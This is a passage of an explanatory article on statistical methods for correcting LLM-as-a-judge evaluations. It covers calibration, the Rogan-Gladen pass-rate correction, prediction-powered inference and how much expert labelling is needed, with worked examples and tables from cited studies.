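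Calibration can also reorder single items if it uses more than one score:

- **Several criteria.** One report scores 5 for accuracy and 2 for style, and another scores 3 and 5. The second has the higher total, but if expert labels show that accuracy should count double, the first wins by 12 to 11.
- **Types of work.** A judge gives a legal memo 8 and a marketing email 7. If it scores memos two points too high and emails correctly, the email should rank first. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) fits a separate adjustment for each judge on each dataset.
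- **Other features.** *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) adds the length of the answer to the judge's score before calibrating, which improved the ranking because judges often favour longer answers.

*Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) instead starts from a ranking that combines several people's opinions, then changes the model's scores as little as possible to fit it. This guarantees the right order, but people have to rank all the items first.

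### Correcting a pass rate

For pass-or-fail verdicts, the correction needs the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of good answers it passes, and its specificity, which is the share of bad answers it fails. The fire-safety table gives a sensitivity of 61.2/72.0 = 0.85 and a specificity of 27.1/28.0 = 0.968.

The formula in the section on search results predicts a judge's pass rate from the true share of good answers and the judge's error rates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves the same equation for the true share, $\theta$. With $p$ for the pass rate, $q_1$ for the sensitivity and $q_0$ for the specificity, this gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

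$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

If the fire-safety judge passes 50% of a new set of answers, the corrected rate is

$$\theta = \frac{0.50 + 0.968 - 1}{0.85 + 0.968 - 1} = \frac{0.468}{0.818} \approx 0.57$$

As a check, if 572 of 1,000 answers are good, the judge passes 486 of them (85%) and 14 of the 428 bad ones (3.2%), for a total of 500 passes.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both rates from a sample of labelled answers. Small errors in the rates matter most when passes are rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the formula to a judge that decided whether two comments on a scientific paper were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. If it called 5% of new pairs similar, the corrected share would be about 2%. If it had misjudged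 two more of the 94 dissimilar pairs, the estimate would fall to zero.

The correction can be badly wrong when a judge's error rates differ between systems. Suppose a judge passes 50% of the answers from each of two chatbots. The rates above apply to the first chatbot, but the second writes more convincing wrong answers, so the judge's specificity for it is only 0.80. Using the first chatbot's rates for both gives each a corrected pass rate of 57%. The second chatbot's true rate is 0.30/0.65, or 46%.

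*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this happening with real exam answers. On biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B.

| Estimate of Gemma's lead, in percentage points | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
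| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference (explained below) | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The raw verdicts put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction made the error two or three times as large. Using separate error rates removed most of the bias but widened the margins of error so much that the estimates were useless.

The formula's denominator, $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, gives some warning. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad answers equally often. Dividing by it magnifies any error in the rest of the calculation. For the fire-safety judge it is 0.818, so errors grow by a factor of 1.2. For Mistral Large judging biology answers, it was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's. Fiedler recommends checking this figure separately for each system. Sharing the rates can still distort a comparison when the figures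 look reassuring. On maths questions the two models' figures were fairly similar, yet the shared correction turned a true lead of 0.3 points into an apparent deficit of 5.7 or 8.9.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines a judge's scores on many items with experts' scores on a random sample of them. Let $\bar{J}_{all}$ be the judge's average over everything, and $\bar{J}_{lab}$ and $\bar{Y}_{lab}$ the judge's and the experts' averages on the sample. The estimate of the average that experts would have given to all the items is

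$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{Y}_{lab} + \lambda\,(\bar{J}_{all} - \bar{J}_{lab})$$

Suppose a judge gives 1,000 essays an average of 6.8. On a random sample of 50, the experts' average is 6.1 and the judge's is 6.6. The judge's higher average over all the essays suggests that the sample was slightly worse than the rest. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate adds the full difference between the judge's two averages to the experts' average, giving 6.1 + 0.2 = 6.3. The method sets $\lambda$ closer to zero when the judge is less reliable, so the estimate stays close to the experts' average when the judge is useless.

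This method corrects the average score but not individual essays' scores. It also needs labels for each system being compared. In Fiedler's biology test, it put the right model ahead but exaggerated the lead almost threefold, so even this method is unreliable with a judge that poor.

The value of the judge's scores depends on its correlation $\rho$ with the experts. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how many expert labels the combined data are worth, where $n$ is the number of labelled items and $N$ the total:

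$$n_{eff} = \frac{n}{1 - \rho^2\,(1 - n/N)}$$

The next table applies it to judges from earlier sections, assuming 50 labelled items out of 1,000.

| Judge and task | Correlation with the human reference | What 50 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, one reviewer's score for a paper | 0.26 | 53 labels |
| GPT-5, average reviewer score for a paper | 0.62 | 79 labels |
| GPT-4o, fire-safety answers | 0.76 | 110 labels |
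| Gemini 3.0 Pro, Linux exam answers | 0.89 | 199 labels |

Arawjo recommends at least 30 expert labels for each system or condition and treats 15 as the minimum. The squared correlation between the judge's scores and the experts' labels should be at least 0.4, and below about 0.2 the judge isn't worth using. The items the experts label have to be a random sample, separate from any items used to tune the prompt. A judge makes fewer mistakes on the items it was tuned on than on the rest, so a correction based on those items will be too small.

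The correction is needed even when agreement is high. In Arawjo's simulations, statistical tests on raw judge scores often showed a difference between two equally good systems. On rating scales, the risk of such a false positive was greatest when weighted kappa was between 0.80 and 0.90. A precise judge with a slight bias towards one system produces a small but very consistent difference, which will be statistically significant. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the false-positive rate could be about 37% instead of the intended 5%, even at a kappa of 0.81.

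More scores from the judge can replace only some of the expert labels. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) calculates that 65 expert reviews and 2,000 model ratings are as informative as 200 expert reviews when the squared correlation between the model's and experts' ratings is 0.70. Matching the 200 reviews would still take at least 200 × (1 − 0.70) = 60 expert reviews, however many model ratings were added. With a squared correlation of 0.10, the minimum would be 180.

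If the judge is reliable on some kinds of work and poor on others, Kim suggests having experts review more of the work it judges poorly. This reduced the number of reviews needed by up to 12.9% when the judge's squared correlations on the two kinds were 0.8 and 0.1, but by barely 2% when they were 0.6 and 0.3.
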